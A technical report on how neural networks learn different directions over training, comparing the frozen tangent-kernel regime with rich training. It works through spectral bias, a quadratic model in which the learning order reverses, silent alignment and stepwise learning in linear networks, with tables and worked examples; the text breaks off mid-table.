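| Share of the labels' squared length along λ = 10, 1, 0.1 | Loss left at t = 0.5 | Loss left at t = 5 | Time until 1% is left |
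|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 4.2% | 0.37% | 1.7 |
| a third each | 42% | 12% | 17.5 |
| 1%, 9%, 90% | 85% | 33% | 22.5 |

When the labels are concentrated on the slowest direction, the loss drops slightly and then falls slowly, halving every 3.5 units of time. But the error along any given direction shrinks at the same rate in every row.

Under gradient flow on the squared loss with a frozen kernel, the loss falls fastest at the start and its curve flattens from then on, whatever the labels. A loss curve that stays level for a while and then drops is therefore a sign that the kernel has changed.

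The labels slightly affect the order if a direction counts as learned once its error falls below a fixed size ε. This takes time ln(|u_k · y|/ε)/λ_k. With ε = 0.01, a direction with eigenvalue 1 and label component 10 takes 6.9 units of time, while one with eigenvalue 0.8 and component 1 takes 5.8 and so is learned first. But the time depends only on the logarithm of the label component, so the labels can only reorder directions whose eigenvalues are fairly close.

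Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used the same decomposition to explain why networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones. They took two classes of images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR, and projected the labels onto the eigenvectors of a two-layer ReLU network's kernel. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. As a worst case, they also set the labels equal to the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and gradient descent fit them very slowly.

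Their theorem guarantees that the formula holds up to a small error if the network is wide enough, but the required width grows at least as the seventh power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples that power alone is 10²¹, so the evidence that the formula holds for networks anyone can train comes from the experiments.

Jacot and colleagues tested a single direction more directly. For 512 MNIST digits, the kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector was almost constant across the digits, so the network corrected its average output fastest. They then chose a target that differed from the network's starting output only along the second eigenvector. Wider networks followed the predicted exponential more closely. Narrower networks converged faster, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

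### Finite steps

With a learning rate η, the factor exp(−λ_k t) becomes (1 − ηλ_k)^m after m steps. In the example, η = 0.1 removes the error in the fastest direction in one step, while the errors in the other two take 44 and 459 steps to fall to 1% of their initial values. A larger η speeds up the slow directions, but above 0.2 the fastest one diverges.

Just below that limit, the order can change. With η = 0.19, each step multiplies the residual along the direction with the largest eigenvalue by −0.9, so it flips sign every step and shrinks slowly. The residual along the middle direction is multiplied by 0.81, so that direction is now learned first. The rule that large eigenvalues are learned first therefore assumes a step size well inside the stable range.

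### Smooth functions first

To study an architecture in general, theorists replace the finite training set with a distribution of inputs, and the eigenvectors become eigenfunctions. The tangent kernels of wide fully connected networks are rotation-invariant, meaning that K(x, x′) doesn't change when both inputs are rotated together. If the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions of any such kernel are the spherical harmonics, which generalise the waves cos(kθ) and sin(kθ) on a circle. Harmonics of higher degree k oscillate more rapidly.

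In a two-layer ReLU network with d-dimensional inputs, the eigenvalue for degree k falls off as k⁻ᵈ when k is large. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove the lower bound for even degrees in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* and combine it with a convergence theorem that holds for arbitrary labels. On an ordinary sphere, where d = 3, a harmonic of degree 20 therefore takes about eight times as long to learn as one of degree 10. This tendency of fixed kernels to fit slowly varying functions first is called spectral bias.

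The bias is severe in high dimensions. All harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues of all the harmonics sum to K(x, x), which is the same at every point of the sphere. With 100-dimensional inputs there are about 4.4 million harmonics of degree 4, so if K(x, x) = 1, their shared eigenvalue can be at most about 1 in 4.4 million.

Lazy training of a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms can never fit a cubic harmonic, because the eigenvalues are exactly zero for odd degrees from 3 upwards. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that bias terms remove these zeros at any depth, and that the eigenvalues then decay no faster than order k⁻ᵈ.

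Cao and colleagues checked the order of learning in a network with 4,096 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 points from a sphere in ten dimensions. The target was a sum of harmonics of degree 1, 2 and 4. The error vanished first on degree 1, then on degree 2, then on degree 4, even when the higher degrees had larger coefficients. Lower degrees also came first under three non-uniform input distributions, for which the harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions.

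The architecture affects how strong the bias is. Geifman, Galun and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* that the kernels of convolutional networks also have polynomially decaying eigenvalues, with eigenfunctions that are products of harmonics over the pixels. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) derives a much slower decay for polynomial networks than for the standard two-layer network, so polynomial networks learn high frequencies sooner when linearised.

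### Predicting the order from the data

Real inputs don't lie evenly on a sphere; they vary much more in some directions than in others. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, propose a formula for this case. Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances of the data along its principal directions. The eigenfunctions are then approximately Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to bell-shaped data. For the polynomial with degree αᵢ in principal direction i, the eigenvalue is approximately

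λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ ⋯, with ℓ = α₁ + α₂ + …

where c_ℓ depends on the kernel, the total degree ℓ and the typical length of the input vectors.

Suppose each extra degree divides c_ℓ by 10, and the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.05 in another. Up to a common factor, a linear function of the first direction has eigenvalue 0.1, a quadratic function of the first direction has 0.01, and a linear function of the second direction has 0.005. The kernel therefore learns the quadratic function before the linear function of the second direction. It learns simpler functions first only if simplicity accounts for the variance of the data in each direction as well as the degree.

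The same eigenvalues also govern how many examples kernel regression needs. Karkada and colleagues predicted how test error changes with training set size on CIFAR-5m (an enlarged relative of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. They used only the covariance of the inputs and a polynomial decomposition of the labels, without building a kernel matrix.

The formula is an approximation that requires the coefficients c_ℓ to fall quickly with the degree and the data to be roughly Gaussian. For the ReLU tangent kernel, the data must also vary along many directions. The reported fit is better on more complex datasets, worsening from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data.

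They then trained three-layer ReLU networks in the rich regime, each on a single polynomial. Polynomials with smaller kernel eigenvalues λ still took longer to learn, but the training time grew as λ^(−1/2). A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times longer, whereas with a frozen kernel it would take 100 times longer. Each network learned only one polynomial, so this doesn't show how several directions compete within one run.

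### Equal eigenvalues

Whitened inputs have been linearly transformed to be uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction. For plain linear regression, the non-zero eigenvalues of XXᵀ then all equal some λ, and the error shrinks at the same speed in every direction. The prediction at time t is the final prediction times 1 − exp(−λt), so the model has no order of learning, even if some directions matter far more for the labels than others. Simon and colleagues recount that a deep linear network trained on whitened inputs first learns the directions most strongly correlated with the labels. The next section derives these label-dependent rates.

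The spectrum of a linearised non-linear network stays uneven after whitening. In Karkada and colleagues' formula, equal variances give all polynomials of the same degree the same learning speed, but c_ℓ still makes the speed differ between degrees.

### Training time as a filter

If training stops at time t, the model has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λ_k t) of the label's component along direction k. In the three-direction example, a model stopped at t = 1 has fitted over 99.9% of the first component, 63% of the second and 10% of the third.

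This is close to ridge regression, which adds a penalty of ρ times the squared size of the weights and keeps a fraction λ_k/(λ_k + ρ). With ρ = 1, the fractions are 91%, 50% and 9%. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) sets ρ = 1/t and proves that the expected squared error of the gradient flow coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for every t and any inputs.

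Their formula for this error also shows when stopping early helps. Completely fitting a direction removes the error from ignoring its signal, but adds error from label noise in proportion to 1/λ_k. In the example, noise adds 100 times more error along the slowest direction than along the fastest. Stopping early therefore helps if the slow directions contain mostly noise, but it also discards any useful signal along them.

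### Classification losses

Everything so far uses the squared loss. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, labels 0 and 1, and an output f that becomes a probability p(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), the linearised model obeys

df/dt = −K₀ (p(f) − y)

The kernel is still constant, but the equation is no longer linear because p is a nonlinear function of f. Applying p to each example separately also mixes the eigenvectors of K₀, so the directions no longer evolve independently. They are still approximately independent at the start, while the outputs are near zero and p(f) ≈ ½ + f/4.

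With one example, label 1 and a starting output of 0, the solution is eᶠ + f = 1 + λt. The output is about 4.6 when λt = 100 and about 9.2 when λt = 10,000. A smaller eigenvalue still slows learning in proportion, but the output keeps growing, because only an infinite output gives a probability of exactly 1. In a real network the weights therefore keep moving, and they eventually leave the region where the linearisation is accurate.

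Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that either of two changes prevents this in wide networks. One is a penalty on the distance of the weights from their starting values. The other is to give every class a positive target probability, as label smoothing does. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the output in the one-example case settles at ln 9, or about 2.2. In both cases the network stays close to its linearised version throughout training, and the gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. (With smoothing and one output per class, this holds for the outputs after subtracting their average, which is all the probabilities depend on.)

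A four-layer network was trained to tell odd from even MNIST digits. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged. With label smoothing it converged, but to values noticeably different from its starting ones, and with a small penalty it hardly moved even at a relatively low width. The theorem requires a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values, so it does not cover ordinary weight decay, which pulls them towards zero.

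## The order of learning in a model that can be solved both ways

With a frozen tangent kernel, the labels have almost no effect on the order in which a model learns its directions. To see how this differs when the kernel can change, George and colleagues use linear regression with squared weights, which is simple enough to solve both with the kernel frozen and with it free.

### The model

The output is f(x) = θ · x, as in plain linear regression, but training doesn't adjust θ directly. Take the singular directions v_λ of the inputs, with squared singular values μ_λ, and build the coefficient vector from them:

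θ = Σ_λ θ_λ v_λ, where θ_λ = ½w_λ²

Gradient flow updates the weights w_λ, one per direction. The model is linear in x and quadratic in these weights. It behaves like a two-layer linear network in which each direction has its own path from input to output, with two equal weights on each path.

Write y_λ = u_λ · y for the component of the labels along direction λ. The squared loss then splits into separate terms:

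ℓ = ½ Σ_λ (√μ_λ θ_λ − y_λ)²

Each term is zero when the coefficient reaches its target, θ*_λ = y_λ/√μ_λ. The direction's input–label correlation is ỹ_λ = √μ_λ y_λ = μ_λθ*_λ. Since the directions don't interact, we can drop the subscript λ.

### Full training

The slope of the loss in w is μ(θ − θ*)w, so gradient flow gives dw/dt = −μ(θ − θ*)w. Because θ = ½w², the coefficient changes at the rate w · dw/dt = −μw²(θ − θ*), and replacing w² by 2θ gives

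dθ/dt = −2μθ(θ − θ*)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. To solve it, follow the quantity q = θ*/θ − 1, which measures how far the coefficient still has to go. Differentiating q and substituting the equation above gives dq/dt = −2ỹq, so q shrinks exponentially and

θ(t) = θ* / (1 + (θ*/θ₀ − 1) · exp(−2ỹt))

For a small positive θ₀ and a positive θ*, θ follows an S-shaped curve over time. While θ is much smaller than θ*, it grows as θ₀ · exp(2ỹt). Past the halfway point, its growth slows and it approaches θ* at the same exponential rate, 2ỹ.

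Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, 2013) derived the same equation for two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs, and concluded that the time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its correlation strength. Whitening makes μ the same in every direction, so their version can't show a conflict between μ and ỹ. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, 2019) allowed unequal input variances. In both papers, the number of directions with any signal is at most the number of outputs, whereas the quadratic model has a single output and can have signal in every input direction.

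### The linearised version

Expanding θ = ½w² to first order around the starting weight w₀ gives

θ_lin = θ₀ + w₀(w − w₀)

The slope of θ_lin in w is always w₀, so the factor w² in the full equation becomes w₀² = 2θ₀:

dθ_lin/dt = −2μθ₀(θ_lin − θ*)

θ_lin(t) = θ* − (θ* − θ₀) · exp(−2μθ₀t)

The formula printed by George and colleagues has μθ₀ in the exponent, without the 2. Their own first example uses the rate given here.

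The two rates come from the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. The gradient of f in w_λ is w_λ(v_λ · x), so the kernel matrix on the training examples has eigenvectors u_λ and eigenvalues μ_λw_λ² = 2μ_λθ_λ. Each eigenvalue starts at 2μθ₀. Linearised training keeps it there, while full training moves it to 2μθ* = 2ỹ. The eigenvectors stay fixed in this model, so the two regimes differ only in the size of the eigenvalues.

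Both versions end at θ*. Neither version changes the coefficient of a direction along which the inputs don't vary. This shared endpoint is special to models in which each coefficient has its own weight and target. A later section covers models without that property.

### Two directions in opposite orders

Take two training examples, x₁ = (2, 0) with label ½ and x₂ = (0, 1) with label 4. The singular directions are the two axes, and both coefficients start at θ₀ = 0.001.

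| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared singular value μ | 4 | 1 |
| Input–label correlation ỹ | 1 | 4 |
| Target θ* | 0.25 | 4 |
| Kernel eigenvalue at the start | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Kernel eigenvalue after full training | 2 | 8 |
| Time to within 1% of target, linearised | 576 | 2,303 |
| Time to within 1% of target, full training | 5.1 | 1.6 |

The times come from the two solutions. When θ₀ is small compared with θ*, they are approximately

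t_lin ≈ ln(100) / (2μθ₀) and t_full ≈ ln(100 · θ*/θ₀) / (2ỹ)

The linearised model learns direction 1 first because the inputs vary more along it, whereas full training learns direction 2 first because its input–label correlation is larger. The ratio of the full-training times t_λ/t_λ′ for two directions λ and λ′ is therefore ỹ_λ′/ỹ_λ, up to logarithmic factors. George and colleagues print this ratio inverted.

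The large difference in absolute speed matters less than it seems, because the linearised model can be trained with a much larger learning rate. Gradient descent on it is stable up to a rate of 2/0.008 = 250, while full training needs a rate below 2/8 = 0.25 near the solution. If each version uses half its own limit, the linearised model fits direction 1 in one step and direction 2 in about 16, while full training fits direction 2 in 13 steps and direction 1 in 40. The order still flips, but linearised training is no longer slower. This is one reason to compare the regimes at equal progress rather than equal time, as George and colleagues do in their experiments with deep networks.

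Since ỹ = √μ · y, the order flips only if the label component along direction 2, the low-variance direction, is more than about √(μ₁/μ₂) times the component along direction 1. That threshold is 2 here, and the actual ratio is 8. With equal label components, both versions learn the directions in the same order but with different spacing, because the learning time is proportional to 1/μ in the linearised model and to 1/√μ under full training, apart from the logarithm. The rich ReLU networks of Karkada and colleagues are not quadratic models, but their learning time also scaled with the kernel eigenvalue to the power −½.

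The order of learning in the linearised model also depends on the starting weights, because the rate is μw₀². If direction 2 started at θ₀ = 0.004 instead of 0.001, the linearised model would learn both directions at the same speed. Full training is much less sensitive to the starting weights, because its learning times depend only logarithmically on θ₀. Even if direction 1 started a hundred times higher, at 0.1, it would still take 2.5 units of time, compared with 1.6 for direction 2.

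### Reversing the order of the training examples

In the two-example dataset, each direction is also a training example, so the model learns the examples themselves in opposite orders. George and colleagues' first example extends this to any number n. They choose numbers μ₁ ≥ … ≥ μₙ > 0 and set

xᵢ = √μᵢ · eᵢ and yᵢ = μₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ / √μᵢ

where eᵢ is the i-th coordinate axis. The input–label correlation of example i is then ỹᵢ = √μᵢ yᵢ = μₙ₋ᵢ₊₁, which is the list of squared singular values read backwards. Here is the case n = 3 with μ = (9, 4, 1) and θ₀ = 0.001:

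| Input | Label | Time to within 1%, linearised | Time to within 1%, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | ⅓ | 256 | 4.6 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 576 | 1.4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 9 | 2,303 | 0.76 |

Linearisation reverses the order completely in this construction, which is deliberately extreme because the shortest input has the largest label. The construction proves that a full reversal is possible, but it gives no estimate of how often one happens. The two orders tend to agree where the labels favour the directions with large kernel eigenvalues, as the labels did on the images that Arora and colleagues examined.

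George and colleagues use the same solutions for mislabelled examples and for misleading features, where a single direction affects many training examples. This report discusses those cases with the experiments on deep networks.

### Between the two extremes

The output multiplier α connects the two solutions. In the quadratic model it replaces the coefficient by θ_α = θ₀ + α(½w² − ½w₀²), with the learning rate divided by α². The same steps as before then give

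dθ_α/dt = −2μ · (θ₀ + (θ_α − θ₀)/α) · (θ_α − θ*)

When α = 1, the middle factor is θ_α, and this is the full equation. As α grows, the middle factor stays closer to θ₀, and the equation approaches the linearised one.

For training to be lazy along a direction, α has to be much larger than θ*/θ₀. In the two-example dataset, that ratio is 250 for direction 1 and 4,000 for direction 2. With α = 100, the times to get within 1% are about 210 and 101, so direction 2 is still learned first. The order switches at around α = 600. With α = 1,000, the times are about 483 and 621. The kernel eigenvalue then grows by 25% along direction 1, where training is nearly lazy, and fivefold along direction 2, where it clearly is not.

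A similar crossover appears in a less artificial model. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* solves a very wide two-layer linear network with random starting weights, on data whose inputs and targets share the same directions. In the notation used here, the exponential that drives learning along a direction has a rate proportional to

μ · √(S² + 4γ²θ*²)

where γ is the richness, S is the sum of the variances of the starting weights in the two layers, and μ now stands for the input variance. If γθ* is small compared with S, the rate is proportional to μ, as in the linearised model. If γθ* is large, the rate is proportional to μθ* = ỹ, as in full training. With S = 2 and γ = 10, a direction with θ* = 1 has a square root of about 20.1, and one with θ* = 0.01 has about 2.01. Strong directions can therefore follow the rich law while weak ones in the same network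 follow the lazy law.

### A vanishing start makes learning sequential

Under full training, a coefficient reaches half its target at time ln(θ*/θ₀ − 1)/(2ỹ). This time grows without limit as θ₀ approaches zero, but the rise from 1% to 99% of the target always takes ln(99)/ỹ. As θ₀ shrinks, the half-target times of coefficients with different ỹ therefore move further apart, until one coefficient finishes rising before the next begins.

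| Start θ₀ | Direction 2 within 1% | Direction 1 within 1% | Size of coefficient 1, as a share of its target, when direction 2 is within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 84% |
| 0.001 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 9% |
| 0.000001 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 0.06% |

In general, by the time the model has learned a direction with correlation ỹ, the coefficient of a direction with a weaker correlation ỹ′ has grown only to about a constant times θ₀^(1 − ỹ′/ỹ). The exponent is positive, so the weaker coefficient goes to zero as θ₀ does.

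This does not happen in the linearised model, where shrinking θ₀ slows learning in every direction by the same factor. For any small θ₀, the model is 68% of the way to its target along direction 2 by the time it has learned direction 1.

Gidel and colleagues study two-layer linear networks whose starting weights line up with the data. They prove that as the starting weights shrink towards zero, each learning curve approaches a step, provided time is measured in units of the logarithm of the starting size. The steps occur at times inversely proportional to the correlations. Under the same rescaling of time, plain linear regression gives a constant function.

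In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) calculate how small the initial coefficients must be for two directions to be learned sequentially, meaning that the stronger one reaches 90% of its target before the weaker one reaches 10% of its own. They use coefficients of the form θ = wᴺ, where N plays the role of depth, and assume that all input variances are equal. For N = 2, if the stronger direction's target is twice as large, the initial coefficients must be below about 0.0007 of the smaller target. If it is only 10% larger, they must be below about 3 × 10⁻²¹ of the smaller target. For N = 4, the paper's bounds put the threshold in the 10% case between 0.00001 and 0.001 of the smaller target.

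The difference comes from early growth, because a coefficient near zero at depth N grows at a rate proportional to θ raised to the power 2 − 2/N. At N = 2 this growth is exponential, so the time before a coefficient becomes large increases only logarithmically as its initial value θ₀ shrinks. At N = 4 that time increases as 1/√θ₀, so the learning times of different directions separate much faster. The two-layer quadratic model therefore shows clear steps only when the directions have quite different correlations or the initial values are much smaller than those used in practice.

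#### When learning one feature changes the others

Outside the singular directions, the waits also depend on what the model has already learned. Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, squares the weights of the original input features instead. (A diagonal linear network is one in which every feature keeps its own weights from layer to layer.) With θᵢ = ¼uᵢ², gradient flow gives

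dθᵢ/dt = θᵢ (rᵢ − Σⱼ Mᵢⱼθⱼ)

where rᵢ is the correlation of feature i with the labels and Mᵢⱼ its inner product with feature j. The bracket is the feature's correlation with the part of the labels that the model hasn't yet explained. A feature becomes active once its bracket, added up over time, reaches ln(1/θ₀).

For example, take two features of length 1 with inner product 0.9 and label correlations 1 and 0.95. Measure time in units of ln(1/θ₀), and let θ₀ go to zero. Feature 1 becomes active at time 1 and quickly explains most of what feature 2 could have contributed, so the bracket of feature 2 drops from 0.95 to 0.05. As a result, feature 2 becomes active only at time 2, whereas it would become active at time 1.05 if the features were uncorrelated. The coefficient of feature 1 then falls from 1 to about 0.76.

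Between these events the weights hardly change. They stay near a saddle point of the loss, where the active features fit the labels as well as they can and the weights on the others are still close to zero. Berthier proves this stepwise pattern for features that are negatively correlated with one another. In one of his simulations, the last feature to become active reduced the loss the most, so even a feature's importance doesn't reliably predict its place in the order. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove the pattern for nearly arbitrary data, including cases in which the number of active features sometimes falls.

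Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extend the result to deeper diagonal networks and describe the wait before a feature is learned as a distance divided by a speed. The speed is the feature's correlation with the part of the labels the model hasn't yet fitted, and the distance depends on the feature's starting weights. With three or more layers, the distance still affects the order of learning however small the starting weights are. In a three-layer network, a feature whose weights all start twice as large has half the distance to cover, so at the beginning of training it can be learned before a feature whose correlation is up to twice as strong.

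The order also depends on the optimiser. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified form of the optimiser Muon, gives every singular direction of an update to a weight matrix the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that in deep linear networks, gradient flow learns the directions one by one, while spectral gradient descent learns them all at the same time and avoids the saddles. The quadratic model shows a similar effect if every weight moves towards its target at speed 1. Direction 1 of the two-example dataset would then be learned at time 0.66 and direction 2 at time 2.78, because w has further to travel along direction 2. The order would flip back, even though the training is not linearised.

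### Directions without signal

If the labels have no component along a direction, its target is θ* = 0 and the full equation becomes dθ/dt = −2μθ², with the solution

θ(t) = θ₀ / (1 + 2μθ₀t)

Under full training, the coefficient decays only as 1/t because the kernel eigenvalue, 2μθ, shrinks with it. In the linearised model the eigenvalue stays at 2μθ₀, so the decay is exponential. With μ = 1 and θ₀ = 1, the coefficient takes 49.5 units of time to fall to 1% of its initial value under full training and 2.3 in the linearised model. Freezing the kernel therefore speeds up learning in this case.

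Directions whose target coefficient is zero add little to the loss when the initial coefficient θ is tiny, because it is already close to its target. With a larger initial value, these directions determine the last part of the loss curve. At late times θ ≈ 1/(2μt), whatever the initial value, so each of these directions still contributes about 1/(8μt²) to the loss after the others have converged exponentially.

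The same slowdown occurs with matrices. Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, use a product XXᵀ to recover a low-rank matrix. If X has more columns than the rank requires, the squared error after T steps falls no faster than 1/T², while with exactly the right number of columns it falls exponentially. The surplus columns have nothing to fit and shrink slowly.

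Using a product FGᵀ of two different factors restores exponential decay, at a rate that depends on the starting scale. In the scalar case θ = ab, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, and for θ* = 0 the product shrinks at the relative rate μ(a² + b²), which is never below μ|a² − b²|. The slow 1/t decay therefore occurs only when the weights are balanced (a² = b²), as they always are in the form ½w².

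### What the model assumes

The coefficients can't be negative, because each has the form ½w². George and colleagues choose the signs of the singular vectors so that every label component is positive or zero, which makes every target reachable. If a label component were negative, full training would move its coefficient towards zero and no further, while the linearised model would continue past zero to the negative target. Writing each coefficient as ab or as a difference of two squares removes the restriction.

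The starting weights can't be zero either. If w₀ = 0, the gradient in w is zero, and neither version ever learns the direction.

The strongest assumption is that the parameterisation already contains the singular directions of the training inputs. An ordinary network starts with random weight matrices that must first align with the useful directions, as the next section describes. As a partial check, George and colleagues trained a standard two-layer network with unconstrained weight matrices on the datasets from their three examples. The learning curves resembled those of the quadratic model, including the flipped order. This suggests that the reversal doesn't depend on giving each direction its own weight, though they tested only data they had constructed for the model.

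## Alignment and stepwise learning in networks with full weight matrices

In the quadratic model, training only has to set the size of each coefficient. With full weight matrices, it also has to turn the weights towards the useful directions. If the starting weights are small, most of the turning happens before the loss visibly falls.

### Learning a matrix direction by direction

A two-layer linear network with d inputs, m hidden neurons and p outputs computes f(x) = UVᵀx. Column j of the d × m matrix V holds the input weights of neuron j, and column j of the p × m matrix U holds its output weights. If the inputs are whitened and the squared loss is averaged over n examples, the loss is, up to a constant,

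ℓ = ½ ‖UVᵀ − C‖², where C = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

Each entry of the input–output correlation matrix C is the average product of one output label and one input. Training amounts to factorising C, which has the singular value decomposition C = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ. A network that has learned direction k responds to the input pattern v_k with the output pattern u_k, scaled by σ_k.

For example, a network might have two inputs and two outputs, where output 1 has correlation 0.75 with input 1 and 0.25 with input 2, and output 2 has the reverse. The singular values of C are then 1 and 0.5. The first direction sets both outputs to the average of the two inputs. The second adds a quarter of the difference (input 1 minus input 2) to output 1 and subtracts the same amount from output 2.

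Saxe and colleagues solved the training of such networks for weights that start aligned and balanced. Aligned means that UVᵀ already has the same singular directions as C, and balanced means that the two layers have equal weight along each of them. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, restate the result. The strength z_k with which the network has learned direction k obeys

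dz_k/dt = 2z_k(σ_k − z_k)

This is the same S-curve as in the quadratic model, with σ_k as the correlation, so the strongest direction rises first. In the example, a network with small starting weights first passes through a stage where both outputs equal the average of the inputs. It learns to distinguish the outputs only later.

With L layers instead of two, the factor 2z becomes L·z^(2 − 2/L), which slows early growth, as depth did in the model of Gissin and colleagues.

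### Silent alignment

What if the weights start in random directions? While they are tiny, the product UVᵀ is negligible next to C, and gradient flow is approximately

dU/dt = CV and dV/dt = CᵀU

The input weights along v_k and the output weights along u_k each grow at a rate of σ_k times the other. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, start from U = 0 and V = √(2ρ)·R, where R has random orthonormal columns and ρ is therefore half the squared length of each neuron's starting input weights. After time t, the input weights along v_k have grown by a factor of cosh(σ_k t), and the output weights along u_k equal the starting input weights along v_k times sinh(σ_k t). Both factors soon grow like e^(σ_k t), so the direction with the largest σ_k outgrows the others exponentially fast.

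Suppose the network in the example has a single hidden neuron that initially responds only to input 1, with ρ = 10⁻⁸. Its input weights are at 45° to both v₁ and v₂, with a component of 0.0001 along each. By t = 4, the first component has grown 27-fold and the second less than 4-fold, so the weights are within 8° of v₁. The loss, which started at 0.625, has fallen by about 0.001%. If ρ were a million times smaller, the angle at t = 4 would be the same and the loss would have changed even less.

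According to Martin and colleagues, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named this phase silent alignment and analysed it through the tangent kernel. Martin and colleagues describe the phase exactly for a random start. In the limit of small ρ, the singular directions of the network's output align with those of C in a time of order one, which doesn't grow as ρ shrinks, while the singular values and the loss stay at their starting values. In simulations with 500 inputs, the alignment curves for different values of ρ fell on top of one another when plotted against t.

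An alignment time of order one can still be long if two singular values are close. The squared error in separating the top k directions from the rest falls as e^(−2(σ_k − σ_{k+1})t). With singular values of 1 and 0.99, it takes until about t = 230 to fall to 1%, but at ρ = 10⁻⁸ the network starts to learn both directions at around t = 9. The remaining misalignment does little harm, since the network learns the two directions at nearly the same time. But the weights finish turning before they grow only if there are gaps between the singular values or the initial weights are extremely small. In very large networks with a continuous range of singular values, Martin and colleagues find that the error at a cut-off with no gap is only guaranteed to fall as 1/t.

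Martin and colleagues study networks with fewer neurons than inputs. If the networks had as many neurons as inputs, RRᵀ would be the identity matrix and the directions would be aligned from the start. Their proofs assume whitened inputs, but they expect early alignment without whitening too, because the terms that involve the input covariance are negligible while the weights are small.

### Steps in the loss

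During alignment, the strength of direction k in the output grows roughly as ρ·e^(2σ_k t), so it becomes comparable to σ_k when t is about ln(1/ρ)/(2σ_k). Martin and colleagues state that, in the limit of small ρ, the network at time t = s·ln(1/ρ) has fully learned every direction with a singular value above 1/(2s) and none of those below.

| ρ | Strength 1 emerges near | Strength 0.5 emerges near | Strength 0.1 emerges near |
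|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | t = 4.6 | t = 9.2 | t = 46 |
| 10⁻⁸ | t = 9.2 | t = 18.4 | t = 92 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | t = 18.4 | t = 36.8 | t = 184 |

Squaring ρ doubles these times, but the rise from 1% to 99% still takes about 4.6 time units for strength 1 and 9.2 for strength 0.5. At ρ = 10⁻⁸, the first rise lasts from roughly t = 7 to 12 and the second from 14 to 23, with a short plateau between them. At ρ = 10⁻⁴, the two rises overlap and the loss curve has no clear step.

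On the plateau, the network's output matrix is the best approximation to C that uses only the first direction, and the loss is 0.125. If a and b are the input and output weights along the second direction, the loss with the first direction already learned is ½(ab − ½)². This loss has zero gradient at a = b = 0, which is a saddle point because the loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Gradient flow passes close to this point and moves away very slowly, because a and b start out tiny.

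Training that stays near one such saddle point after another is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Each stay lasts a time of order ln(1/ρ), and each move to the next saddle takes a time of order one. If the network has m neurons and C has more than m directions, the network learns the m strongest directions and then stops learning.

Stopping training early therefore leaves some directions almost fully learned and others barely learned, whereas a linearised model fits all directions equally fast on whitened inputs. In the example with ρ = 10⁻⁸, the rich network has learned about 99.9% of the first direction and less than 1% of the second at t = 13.

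In large networks, if C has hundreds of singular values spread over a range, the separate drops in the loss merge into a smooth decline as the threshold 1/(2s) falls from the largest singular values to the smallest. Martin and colleagues prove this for networks whose width and numbers of inputs and outputs all grow in proportion. A network with a smooth loss curve may therefore still be learning its directions one after another.

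### Unequal layers

The gradient of each layer is proportional to the weights of the other layer, so the layer with the smaller weights learns faster. Gradient flow also keeps the imbalance VᵀV − UᵀU constant throughout training. If E = UVᵀ − C is the error, then dU/dt = −EV and dV/dt = −EᵀU, so UᵀU and VᵀV both change at the same rate, −(VᵀEᵀU + UᵀEV). In the setting of Martin and colleagues, the imbalance is 2ρ times the identity matrix.

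This constant controls how lazy a linear network is. Take a single direction with input weight a, output weight b and strength z = ab, and call the imbalance λ = b² − a². The tangent kernel for an input of size 1 is a² + b². Since (a² + b²)² = (b² − a²)² + 4a²b², the kernel is always

√(λ² + 4z²)

It starts near |λ| if the output starts near zero, and ends at √(λ² + 4σ²).

| Imbalance λ | Kernel at the start | At the end, σ = 1 | At the end, σ = 0.5 |
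|---|---|---|---|
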